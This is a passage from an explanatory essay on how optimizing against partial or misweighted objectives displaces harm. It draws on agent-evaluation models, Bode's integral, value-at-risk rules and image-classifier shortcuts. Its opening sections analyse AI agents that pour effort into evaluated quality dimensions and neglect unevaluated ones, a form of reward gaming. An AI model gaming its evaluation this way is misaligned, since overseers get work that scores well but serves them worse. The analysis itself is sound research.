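Rewarding each additional dimension draws more effort away from those still unrewarded, as the concentration claim predicts. But total quality is lowest when three dimensions are evaluated and recovers as more are added. When nine are evaluated, the last neglected dimension has lost almost half its quality, but the total is only about 1 percent below its maximum.

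In general, the total is lowest when the evaluation covers a share (1 − *λ*)/(2 − *λ*) of the dimensions. This share is a third in this example but one eleventh if *λ* is 0.9. An agent that follows its evaluation this closely does the most damage when the evaluation covers a single dimension, which lowers total quality to 5.8.

The first row lies outside Wang and Huang's model, which requires at least one evaluated dimension. The row looks perfect because the agent spends its whole budget whether or not anyone evaluates its work. If evaluation also made the agent work harder, evaluating some dimensions could be better than evaluating none.

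The steady decline in the third column also depends on assuming that each new reward adds to the total. Suppose instead that the designers split ten points of reward equally among the evaluated dimensions. Each unevaluated dimension then gets 0.08 units of effort when all ten points go to one dimension, 0.16 when three dimensions share them, 0.20 when five do and 0.24 when nine do. Total quality rises too, from 5.5 to 7.9, 8.9 and 9.9. Every reward after the first leaves the unevaluated dimensions better off, which is the opposite of the concentration claim. This happens because each new reward shrinks the existing ones, so the dimensions that were already evaluated draw less effort from the rest.

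### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that each pair in a fixed fraction of tool pairs adds another, such as whether the agent uses the output of one tool properly in the next. The number of dimensions then grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero.

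That follows from the assumptions, but the assumption that a fixed fraction of tool pairs interact is a strong one. Wang and Huang defend it by arguing that combining tools would be pointless if none of them interacted. But each tool could interact with only a few others. If each of a hundred tools interacts with five others, only 250 of the 4,950 possible pairs interact. If each tool still has only a few partners as more tools are added, dimensions grow in proportion to tools, and evaluation could keep up.

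Part (c) of the proposition makes the stronger claim that, with enough tools, the agent's distortion exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. The one-line proof relies on distortion always rising as coverage falls, citing Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 compares the agent with the ideal under a single evaluation, and doesn't compare different evaluations. In the ten-dimension example, reducing coverage from three dimensions to one raised total quality.

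The next table extends that example to more tools. Every pair of tools interacts, and the evaluation covers one dimension per tool. Losses are percentages of the best possible total quality. In the fourth column, each evaluated dimension earns 1 point. In the last column, the total is 1 point for every dimension, evaluated or not, but only the evaluated dimensions share those points.

| Tools | Dimensions | Share evaluated | Loss with 1 point each | Loss with shared points |
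|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 5.6% | 14.7% |
| 20 | 210 | 9.5% | 3.4% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 72.7% |

With 1 point for each evaluated dimension, the loss shrinks as the number of tools grows, because the few evaluated dimensions take little effort from each of the many others. Each unevaluated dimension gets 45 percent of its ideal effort with four tools and 94 percent with a hundred. The evaluated dimensions exceed their ideal effort by more as tools are added, but they never get more than four times the ideal. With shared points, the loss grows towards 100 percent, as Wang and Huang expect. Their conclusion therefore also requires the assumption that the evaluation rewards each dimension it covers more strongly as it covers a smaller share of them.

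They suggest testing the proposition by giving one model more and more tools and measuring quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. A decline alone wouldn't confirm it, because a fixed budget spread over more dimensions leaves less for each even when the agent divides it ideally. The test would need to compare the decline with that of an agent working without the evaluation.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, already builds in the pessimistic answer. It turns the distortion index into a score from 0 to 1 for how poorly a set of test questions covers a dimension. If no question tests honesty, honesty scores 1. For agents with tools, the library multiplies the score by a factor that depends only on the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so any dimension that scored above about 0.15 now scores 1,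 whatever the reward weights are. The library's documentation describes the factor as heuristic.

Wang and Huang also consider using one reward model to judge the agent's whole performance, but object that a single score covers only one dimension. Yet in their own model, the agent adds all the evaluated qualities into one sum before acting on them. An overall score that rises with every quality gives each one a positive effective weight, though it may still weigh them badly.

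### Rewarding everything at the wrong rates

Weighting dimensions incorrectly can reduce quality more than omitting some of them. Suppose the evaluation in the ten-dimension example covers every dimension but awards 10 points instead of 1 for one of them. That dimension then receives 7.7 of the ten units of effort, and total quality falls to 7.3, compared with 9.4 under the worst evaluation that omitted dimensions but weighted the rest correctly.

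Cross and colleagues proved that an objective that rises with every valued attribute can still lead to the worst point on the frontier. They call such an objective a *tradeoff proxy* because it can differ from what people want only in how it trades the attributes off. For any point on the frontier, they construct a contour line (a set of states with equal proxy scores) that touches the feasible states only at that point and passes just outside them everywhere else. The contour slopes downwards all the way, so a proxy that rises with every attribute can have it. The chosen point is then the feasible state with the highest score.

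In their restaurant example, buying cheaper ingredients lets the agent serve more meals but makes customers less happy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose meals and satisfaction are each scored from 0 to 10, the squares of the two scores can sum to at most 100, and the owner values the total of the two scores. The best state has both at 7.1, for a total of 14.1. If the agent's objective counts meals three times as heavily as satisfaction, the agent chooses 9.5 for meals and 3.2 for satisfaction, for a total of 12.6. If the objective counts meals ten times as heavily, the total falls to 10.9.

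Fixed weights never bring satisfaction all the way to zero here as long as satisfaction has some weight, but a curved objective can. Suppose the agent maximizes the number of meals plus a fortieth of the square of satisfaction. More satisfaction always raises this score, but the first few units add less than the meals given up for them would have. The agent therefore serves ten units of meals and satisfies nobody, for a total of 10, the lowest on the frontier.

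Counting every attribute guarantees that the agent ends on the frontier. For example, it won't choose an outcome with no meals served and unhappy customers, because it could improve both. An objective that agrees with people about only most outcomes doesn't guarantee this. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches. Its values match people's for three of the four settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide.

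Cross and colleagues suggest estimating how likely training is to produce a bad tradeoff proxy by assuming that training favours simple objectives. But one can make that estimate as high or as low as one likes by choosing the language used to measure simplicity.

The shape of the frontier determines how wrong the weights must be to do serious damage. On the restaurant's curved frontier, giving meals 1 percent too much weight barely changes anything. Suppose instead that meals and satisfaction trade off one for one and must sum to 10, and the owner values the sum of their square roots. The best state is 5 of each. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum with meals 1 percent too heavy chooses 10 units of meals and no satisfaction, and no point on the frontier is worse for the owner. The remodelling contractor faced a similar trade-off. An hour was equally easy to spend on speed or on detail,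 so the slightest difference in pay decided where all the hours went.

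## Two proved trade-offs in control engineering and finance

In every model so far, how much damage moved to the unprotected attributes depended on assumptions about what the optimizer needed and what it lost by taking more. A theorem in control engineering shows that, for a very broad class of controllers, suppressing trouble in one place moves it elsewhere. A theorem in financial economics describes an investor who obeys a rule against large losses as cheaply as possible. Neither theorem mentions attributes or proxy objectives, so this section explains each in its own terms before comparing it with the farm.

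### How feedback can make errors worse

Cruise control measures a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and opens the throttle if the car is too slow. This is *feedback*, in which a controller acts on the gap between a measurement and a target. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the measurement off target, such as a hill or a gust of wind.

Engineers break disturbances into sine waves. Rolling hills make a slow wave and a bumpy road makes a fast one. In a linear system, where doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, each wave passes through separately, so engineers can study one frequency at a time. They measure frequency, *ω*, in radians per second (rad/s), where 6.3 rad/s is about one cycle a second.

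The *sensitivity*, *S*(*ω*), is the ratio of the error at frequency *ω* with feedback to the error without it. Feedback removes nine tenths of the error if the magnitude |*S*| is 0.1, and doubles the error if |*S*| is 2.

Feedback can enlarge an error because corrections arrive late. If a correction is half a cycle late, the controller pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. The *loop gain*, *L*, is the correction per unit of error, written as a complex number to represent both its size and its timing. The error *e* equals the disturbance *d* minus the correction *Le*, so *e* = *d*/(1 + *L*), and the ratio of error to disturbance is *S* = 1/(1 + *L*). With a prompt correction and *L* = 9, the error is a tenth of the disturbance. If the correction is half the size of the error and half a cycle late, *L* = −0.5 and the error is twice the disturbance.

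### Bode's integral

The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that, under certain conditions, the frequencies where feedback helps and those where it hurts balance exactly:

∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

*Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2025) gives the conditions. The system must be stable with and without feedback. The loop gain must be a ratio of two polynomials whose denominator is at least two degrees higher than the numerator, so that the gain falls at least as fast as 1/*ω*² at high frequencies.

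Because of the logarithm, the balance applies to ratios. A controller that cuts errors to a tenth over a band 10 rad/s wide must amplify errors at other frequencies, for example by a factor of ten over another band of that width, or by 1.26 over a band ten times as wide.

For example, suppose the loop gain is *k*/(1 + *s*)², where *s* is *ω* times the square root of −1. With *k* = 9, feedback cuts the slowest errors to a tenth of their size and enlarges those near 3.5 rad/s by a factor of 1.8. An engineer can raise *k* to 99 to cut the slowest errors to a hundredth, but errors near 10 rad/s are then five times as large as they would be without a controller.

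The trade-off is worse for a system that is unstable without feedback. An *unstable pole* at *p* means that a small error grows like *e*^(*pt*) if uncorrected. For such a system, the integral equals π times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles, so feedback must enlarge errors more than it reduces them.

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) compared the designer to a ditch digger who can choose where to pile the dirt but can't get rid of any of it.

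If the loop gain falls more slowly than 1/*ω*², feedback can suppress disturbances more than it amplifies them. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the example of a loop gain of (*s* + 1)/*s*², which falls as 1/*ω*. The integral is −π/2 instead of zero, and |*S*| never rises above about 1.15. They show that the improvement depends on how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it. But sensors, motors and flexible structures all add lag, so the gain of a physical loop usually falls faster than 1/*ω*.

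### How high the peak must be

Bode's integral fixes the total but not how high |*S*| must go at any one frequency, which depends on the range of frequencies over which the designer can spread the increase. Suppose a controller keeps |*S*| at *ε* or less up to some frequency *ω*₁ and has almost no effect above a higher frequency Ω, so |*S*| is 1 there.

Up to *ω*₁, ln|*S*| is at most −ln(1/*ε*), so this band contributes at most −*ω*₁ ln(1/*ε*) to the integral. Frequencies above Ω contribute nothing, because ln 1 is zero. For the total to be zero, the band between *ω*₁ and Ω must contribute at least *ω*₁ ln(1/*ε*). That band is Ω − *ω*₁ wide, and the highest value in it can't be lower than the average. The peak, *M*, therefore satisfies

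ln *M* ≥ *ω*₁ ln(1/*ε*)/(Ω − *ω*₁)

If Ω is 100 rad/s and the controller must cut errors to a tenth, the peak is at least as high as this:

| Errors cut to a tenth up to (rad/s) | Band left for amplification (rad/s) | Smallest possible peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 75 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 to 80 rad/s gives the designer eight times as much amplification to place and less than a quarter of the room for it. The logarithm of the peak therefore rises 36-fold, and the peak itself rises from 1.29 to 10,000. In the fixed-requirement model, the requirement stayed at *R* units however many attributes the designers protected, and only the room shrank.

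These are the best possible cases, with the amplification spread evenly. An unstable pole at *p* raises the bound further, because it adds π*p* to the amount that the remaining band must absorb. When errors are cut to a tenth up to 25 rad/s, a single unstable pole at 5 rad/s raises the smallest possible peak from 2.15 to 2.66.

### Why unlimited bandwidth removes the peak

If Ω is very large, the same total spreads so thinly that errors grow only slightly at any frequency. When errors are cut to a tenth up to 50 rad/s, the smallest possible peak is 10 if Ω is 100, 1.13 if it is 1,000, and 1.01 if it is 10,000. Bode's integral is zero in all three cases, so it forces concentration only when something else limits the frequencies the designer can use.

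In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) argues that a thin layer of amplification is hard to build, in reply to some theorists who concluded that the integral is not much of a restriction. To keep |*S*| just above 1 over a huge range, the loop gain must shrink in a very precise way, so the hardware has to behave as designed at every frequency in that range. Real hardware becomes unpredictable above some frequency, which Stein calls the *available bandwidth*. Above it, designers can only make sure that the loop gain falls quickly.

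A digital controller has a frequency limit even in theory, because it takes measurements at fixed intervals and can't tell apart waves that are too fast for them. In a companion paper on such controllers, Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a version of the integral that covers only a finite range of frequencies, so the amplification has to occur within that range.

Control of other systems is limited because they first move the wrong way, as an aeroplane can sink briefly when the pilot starts to climb. For a stable system of this kind, Schuster gives a second integral that must be zero. It weights ln|*S*| at each frequency *ω* by 2*z*/(*z*² + *ω*²), where *z* is lower for systems that move the wrong way for longer. Half of the total weight lies below *z*, so a controller that cuts errors to a tenth at all frequencies up to *z* must enlarge them at least tenfold at some higher frequency, even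 with perfect hardware and unlimited bandwidth.

### Two unstable aircraft

Balancing a stick on one's hand gets harder as the stick gets shorter. Stein explains this with the integral. A stick of length *ℓ* has an unstable pole at √(*g*/*ℓ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and people can control their hands well only up to about two cycles a second. Even if they spread the amplification evenly over that range, the sensitivity is about 2.3 for a three-foot stick, 4.1 for a one-foot stick and 7.4 for a six-inch one, which leaves almost no margin for mistakes.

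The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1984 to 1992, was about as hard to control as the one-foot stick. Its unstable pole was as high as 6 rad/s, at which an uncorrected pitch error doubles in about an eighth of a second. Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 rad/s. For good control up to about 3 rad/s, the integral requires a peak of about 1.75. For a stable aircraft, the same calculation gives 1.08.

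The military specification required a *phase margin* of 45 degrees, meaning that the loop had to remain stable even if its corrections came an extra eighth of a cycle late. A controller based on Stein's calculation reached only 35 degrees. Several design teams had already tried and failed to find a better one, arguing heatedly about what each was doing wrong. The aircraft flew only because it got an exemption from the specification. Stein complained that a short calculation at the beginning would have shown the teams how little phase margin they could achieve.

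Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this account for NASA with detailed models of the X-29. In six models covering different speeds, altitudes and control modes, the peak ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 and was generally higher where the aircraft was more unstable. Grauer also confirmed the figure of 40 rad/s for the available bandwidth, but gave a different reason for it. Stein had attributed it to fuselage bending and the speed of the flight computer. Grauer found that the bending started only at about 70 rad/s, and that the main limit came from the control program and the actuators, which move the control surfaces.

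In one of the models, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with the basic controller. It fell to 16 when Grauer added the pitch sensor and some filters, and rose to 40 with a component that makes the controller react earlier. The integral of ln|*S*| was the same in all three versions, as Bode's law requires, so the designers could only change the bandwidth over which they spread this fixed total.

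Grauer then turned to the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Its unstable pole reaches only about 3.1 rad/s, compared with 6 for the X-29. But its structure starts to bend at about 33 rad/s, roughly half the X-29's figure, which leaves less usable bandwidth. Stein's formula, with an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s based on the hardware, predicted lower peaks than the detailed models, which had peaks above 2.5 in some flight conditions. The safety margins Grauer measured directly in those models were still adequate. Good margins are not guaranteed when the peak is high, but they are still possible. Grauer concludes that the simple calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise for designing a controller.

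### An investor who must limit the chance of a loss

Banks often limit their *value at risk*, the loss they should exceed only with a small probability, such as 1 percent. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) work out how an investor with a fixed amount of money would best respond to such a limit. The investor insures against moderate losses but not the worst ones. In a very bad outcome, the investor loses more than they would have without the limit.

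In the model, an investor buys wealth today for each possible future, or *state of the world*. A claim on a state pays one dollar if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Claims on a market crash are expensive relative to their probability, because money is scarce then and everyone wants more of it. The investor's budget limits the total cost of the claims.

An invented example has three states. Good times have an 80 percent chance, and a claim that pays one dollar if they occur costs 62.5 cents. A slump and a crash each have a 10 percent chance, but the same claim costs 12.5 cents for the slump and 25 cents for the crash. The investor has $100 and gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth, so the investor spends on each state in proportion to its probability. Spending $80 on good times, $10 on the slump and $10 on the crash buys the amounts in the first row of this table.

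| Rule | Wealth in good times | Wealth in a slump | Wealth in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 80 | 40 |
| Below $90 at most 10% of the time | 126.2 | 90 | 39.4 |
| Shortfall below $90 worth at most $7.50 | 118 | 90 | 60 |
| Never below $90 | 106 | 90 | 90 |

Without a rule, wealth falls below $90 in both the slump and the crash, which together have a 20 percent chance. A regulator requires that this happen no more than 10 percent of the time. The investor has to raise wealth to $90 in one of the two states and may leave the other alone. Raising wealth in the slump from $80 to $90 takes ten more claims at 12.5 cents each, or $1.25. Raising it in the crash from $40 to $90 takes fifty more claims at 25 cents each, or $12.50. Either choice satisfies the regulator, so the investor insures the slump because it is cheaper.

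The extra money for the slump has to come from the other two states. After spending $11.25 on the slump, the investor divides the remaining $88.75 between good times and the crash in the same eight-to-one ratio as before. The investor ends up below $90 half as often, but wealth in the worst case, a crash, falls from $40 to $39.4.

Basak and Shapiro prove that this happens in general. A worse state costs more to insure because the gap to the floor is wider and each dollar there is more expensive. An extra dollar also does the investor more good in a worse state, but not enough to make up for the higher cost. The investor therefore leaves the most expensive states uninsured, up to the full probability the rule allows. The investor's wealth and attitude to risk don't affect which states these are.

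The rule also changes how the investor trades along the way. Under the best plan, the investor aims for either the floor or something far below it, and nothing in between. If the market falls and it becomes uncertain which will happen, the investor may buy more shares than an unregulated investor would, hoping a recovery will bring wealth back up to the floor.

### Limiting the expected loss instead

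Basak and Shapiro attribute the problem to a rule that depends only on whether wealth is below the floor, not on how far below. They propose limiting the expected loss, with each dollar of shortfall weighted by what a dollar costs in that state. In the example, the unregulated investor's shortfall is worth $13.75, which is 10 × $0.125 for the slump plus 50 × $0.25 for the crash. Limiting the probability of a loss reduces this only to $12.64.

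Suppose the regulator limits it to $7.50. Every claim that the investor adds below the floor now helps to meet the limit in proportion to its price, so the investor acts as if all these claims were discounted by the same percentage, about 39 percent here. In a crash, this raises the amount worth buying from 36.9 to 60. In a slump, the investor would want 73.8 at full price and 120 at the discount, but the discount ends at 90, so wealth stops there.

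Wealth in a crash is now higher than it was with no rule. Basak and Shapiro prove that in their model a limit of this kind never makes the worst states worse. It also never leads the investor to hold a larger share of wealth in stocks than an unregulated investor would. The investor pays for the protection mainly in good times, when wealth drops from 128 to 118.

They also estimate that, for a range of plausible investors, losses in the worst states are often two to ten times as large under a limit on probability as under a limit on expected loss. Most of this gap comes from how much the limit on expected loss reduces those losses. The limit on probability makes them only 1 to 10 percent larger than with no limit.

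The result also depends on how prices move. Basak and Shapiro assume that prices change smoothly, so the investor can adjust continuously. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps and finds that they lead the investor to insure more of the bad states, which makes the problem less severe.

When many investors follow the rule, their trades move prices. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, this makes share prices more volatile when the market is down and less volatile when it is up. They suggest this might help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but don't test it. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, builds on the same model and finds that such investors tend to make the market less volatile overall, with undesirable effects in some cases.

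### What each budget holds fixed

Bode's law fixes the total of ln|*S*| across frequencies. It follows from the mathematics of the loop, whatever the designer's goals, so it holds for a badly designed controller as well as for the best one. Measured in logarithms, every reduction at one frequency is matched by an equal increase at others, so the displacement share is always 100 percent. Designers can only choose where the amplification goes and how widely it spreads.

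The investor's budget fixes spending but not losses. Of the extra $1.25 that went into the slump, $1.11 came from good times and only 14 cents from the crash. The rule did reduce losses overall, since the expected shortfall below $90 fell from $6 to about $5.06. The budget also allowed the investor to meet the rule by insuring the crash and leaving the slump alone, but that would have left only $110 in good times. The losses end up in the worst state because the investor looks for the cheapest way to comply.

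The farm manager is more like the investor, because its budget doesn't determine how much the omitted attributes must lose. When the designers protect the aquifer, the manager can harvest less maize instead of making up the whole shortfall elsewhere, just as the investor accepted less wealth in good times.

The farm's losses add up to a constant only if the requirement is fixed and the open attributes can fall far enough to meet it. Each attribute has a lower bound, whereas |*S*| has no upper limit. The farm can also escape its fixed requirement in ways that have no equivalent in Bode's law. The owner might accept a smaller contract, or the manager might find a way to grow the same maize with less water.

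Basak and Shapiro's result bears more directly on how designers word their rules. If they tell the manager that no more than one of the four omitted attributes may fall, it will choose whichever one it gains most by sacrificing, however much people would miss it. A limit on total harm would avoid this, because every further unit of damage would count against the manager, whichever attribute it affected. But Neth's objection about measurement applies here too, since the designers would need to know how far all four attributes had fallen and how much each loss hurts.

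## Image classifiers that rely on several misleading cues

When computer vision researchers stop an image classifier from relying on one misleading cue, it often makes more mistakes because of another. This pattern closely resembles the concentration claim. But Alavi shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) that many of these mistakes would occur even if the classifier relied on the remaining cues exactly as much as before, so an increase in mistakes doesn't by itself show that the classifier has shifted its reliance onto those cues.

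### Cars in the wrong place

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not afterwards. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts more broadly, as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. For example, some models for diagnosing COVID-19 did much worse once researchers removed cues such as hospital tags from the images.

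Most early research assumed that a set of images contained only one misleading cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two at once. Each image shows a car in the middle, a background scene and another object on the right. The classifier must label the car as an "urban" type, such as a hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a truck. In training, 95 percent of urban cars appear in front of an urban scene, such as an alley, and 95 percent appear next to an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear on field or forest roads, and next to cows or horses, in the same proportions. The two cues are independent within each type of car, so both match the car in 90.25 percent of images. Both mislead in 0.25 percent, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images.

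Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods for removing shortcuts. One of these methods, SUBG, resamples the training images so that a chosen cue no longer correlates with the label. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Cue balanced in training | Same mix as in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
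| None | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing the background corrected the errors the background had caused, but accuracy fell by 30 points on images where only the object was misleading. Balancing the object lowered accuracy by 49 points on images where only the background was misleading. Neither change hurt accuracy on images where both cues were misleading, which were already the hardest. Balancing both cues brought the groups to similar but low accuracy, probably because so few training images had two misleading cues. DI, another method given the same information, classified at least 86 percent of images correctly in every group.

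Some methods use a partly trained classifier to guess which training images contain a misleading cue. After one pass through the training images, the classifier relied mostly on the background. When one of these methods, EIIL, used that version, the accuracy lost to a misleading background fell from 15.3 to 4.2 points, but the accuracy lost to a misleading object rose from 11.2 to 24.7. After a second pass, the classifier relied more on the object. With this version, the loss from the object fell from 11.2 to 6.8 points, but the loss from the background rose from 15.3 to 21.5.

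The researchers also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a common network's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Retraining the network's last layer on restyled images made it rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because the difference amounts to only three of ImageNet's 50 test images of cartons, and the watermark's effect across all classes barely changed.

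Li and colleagues called for a theory of the effect. Two years later, *MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing reliance on several shortcuts at once, still described the interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

### A weighted vote

In Alavi's model, an image contains a *core* feature, such as the car itself, and several shortcuts, each with a weight. The weights of the core feature and any shortcuts that match the right label count for that label, and the weights of misleading shortcuts count against it. The *margin* is the total weight for the right label minus the total against it, and the classifier is right if the margin is above zero.

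Designers *cover* a shortcut by randomizing the cue in every training image, for instance by pasting each car onto a random background. The cue then no longer predicts the label, so training gives it a weight of zero. This sense of "cover" is narrower than the one used for attributes. Here, people value accuracy on each kind of image rather than the shortcuts themselves.

Suppose the core has a weight of 3, shortcut A has 2 and shortcut B has 4. The table shows the margin in each case.

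| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing covered | A covered | B covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| A only | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| B only | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| A and B | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

When only B misleads, the core and A together outweigh it, with a margin of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Covering A removes its support for the right label, so the margin falls to −1 and the classifier gets these images wrong. When both shortcuts mislead, covering A removes evidence against the right label, and the margin improves from −3 to −1.

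Alavi proves that both effects are general. The worst group is the one where every uncovered shortcut misleads. Covering one of those shortcuts always raises this group's margin, so accuracy on the worst group never falls as coverage grows. But it also lowers the margin of every group in which the shortcut was helping. The classifier starts to misclassify such a group exactly when the group's margin was above zero and no larger than the weight of the covered shortcut.

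Accuracy on the worst group may not improve even if it never falls. After A is covered, the classifier still gets the worst group wrong and also gets a second group wrong. Covering B instead lets it get every group right, because the core feature outweighs A. In general, the classifier gets every group right once the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined. Designers therefore need the fewest edits if they cover the heaviest shortcuts first.

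### Losing a cue that was helping

In one version of the theory, the classifier is a logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability, and it has unlimited training data. A cue that matches the label in a fraction *ρ* of training images gets the weight

ln(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*))

A cue that is right 95 percent of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that is right half the time has a weight of zero. In this model, the cues are independent of one another for a given label, so each weight depends only on how reliable that cue is. B's weight stays at 4 after the designers cover A.

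The weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so nothing moves from A to B the way demand moves from a protected attribute to the open ones under a resource budget. The new errors occur on images where A pointed to the right class and B to the wrong one. B pushed the classifier toward the wrong class just as strongly before, but A outweighed it.

The UrbanCars results are consistent with this. A classifier that ignores the background should do equally well whether or not the background misleads. After SUBG balanced the background, accuracy on images with a misleading object was 56.2 percent if the background matched the car and 56.8 percent if it didn't. Both figures lie between the accuracies before balancing, 86.4 and 28.4 percent, as they should if the other weights were unchanged. The 30-point loss therefore doesn't require an increase in the object's weight, though these results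 don't rule one out.

Reliance can shift from one cue to another if the cues aren't independent. If A and B always agreed in training, for example, the classifier could split its reliance between them, and covering A would then shift all of that reliance to B.

Alavi's second version applies to training images in which the core and the uncovered shortcuts always match the label. Here a cue's vote depends on how strongly it appears in the image, and the classifier's weights are scaled to a fixed overall length. In one example with three shortcuts, covering the first raises the scaled weight of the second from 0.467 to 0.548. The core's weight rises by the same proportion, so the second shortcut is no stronger relative to the core than before. Someone who measured only the second shortcut's weight would probably miss this and conclude that reliance had moved.

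### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs

Alavi tested the theory on deep networks trained to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Each photograph had four added shortcuts: a white or black patch in one corner, a faint red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut matched the animal in 95 percent of training images. Alavi trained five networks for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts and tested them on all 16 combinations of matching and misleading shortcuts. The table averages results over all sets of the same size.

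| Shortcuts covered | Accuracy on the training mix | Average over the 16 groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 51% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 98% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96% | 53% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 73% | 72% | 70.9% |

Almost all of the improvement came with the last shortcut. The theory predicts this, because the animal had less weight in these networks than any single shortcut.

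The voting model also explains why the average over groups stays near 50 percent until then. Suppose the animal doesn't affect the network's decision and only the uncovered shortcuts vote. Reversing all of those shortcuts reverses the decision, so each group the network gets right has an opposite group it gets wrong, and exactly half the groups are wrong whatever the weights. Covering another shortcut changes which groups are wrong but not how many. This resembles the farm model, where rules moved the loss around without reducing it, but the total stays constant here because of a symmetry in the groups rather than a fixed requirement.

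In individual groups, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when Alavi covered a shortcut that had been helping but left a misleading one uncovered. Accuracy rose by 28.1 points when the newly covered shortcut had itself been misleading. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6 percent went in the predicted direction.

When none of the uncovered shortcuts was misleading, covering another still lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, and by 24.5 points when Alavi covered the last one. The prediction was that accuracy would not change, because the network should already have been choosing the label that the core indicated. This assumes that the core always indicates the right label, but some cats look like dogs. The network had used the shortcuts to classify those photographs correctly, and without them it could use only the animal. This is also why accuracy on the training mix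 dropped from 99 to 73 percent.

Alavi measured reliance on each shortcut by switching the cue and recording how much the network's output changed. With nothing covered, the average was 5.5 units per shortcut. Across the networks with partial coverage, the average for the uncovered shortcuts was 5.3, so reliance on them didn't rise overall. However, one of the five original networks barely used the stripes at first, but after Alavi covered the other three shortcuts and retrained it, the stripes had a clear effect on its output. This shift to a new cue can't happen when the weights are fixed.

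### Eight shortcuts, four of them covered

Alavi then added four more shortcuts to the same photographs, including a dot in the centre and a small checkerboard, and covered only the first four. In 15 groups, at least one of the four uncovered shortcuts misleads while all four covered ones match the animal. Average accuracy on these groups fell from 89.7 to 47.3 percent. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 and rose in none. In the other four, only one shortcut misled, and the three remaining uncovered ones could still outweigh it.

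The symmetry argument gives almost the same figure, 46.7 percent. If the network's answer depends on four shortcuts and not on the animal, it gets 8 of the 16 possible groups right. Excluding the one group in which no shortcut misleads leaves 7 right out of 15. This result requires no change in the weight of the four uncovered shortcuts. Before Alavi covered the first four, they had usually been enough to correct errors caused by the others.

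Having so many shortcuts also makes them harder to find. One test is to change a single cue and check whether the classifier's answer changes. With eight shortcuts, the answer almost never changed because the other seven outweighed the altered cue, and in three of five runs this test found no shortcuts at all. By measuring how far the output moved, even when the answer stayed the same, Alavi's procedure found all eight in every run. Covering them raised accuracy on the worst group from zero to 71.2 percent.

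### Birds with a background and a watermark

The cats and dogs were an extreme case, since the networks had learned almost nothing about the animals. In Alavi's other main test, a network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Alavi pasted each bird onto a land or water scene, which matched the bird in 95 percent of training images, and used a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark as a second cue that was right 90 percent of the time. This table shows the percentage of birds the network classified correctly.

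| Misleading cues | Nothing covered | Background covered | Watermark covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Background only | 91.9 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 98.6 |
| Watermark only | 97.3 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Both | 66.5 | 93.5 | 85.8 | 98.3 |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on images where only the background was misleading. However, accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 percent with the background covered, 85.8 percent with the watermark covered, and 98.2 percent with both covered. The background was the stronger shortcut, so covering it first raised worst-group accuracy more, as the theory predicts.

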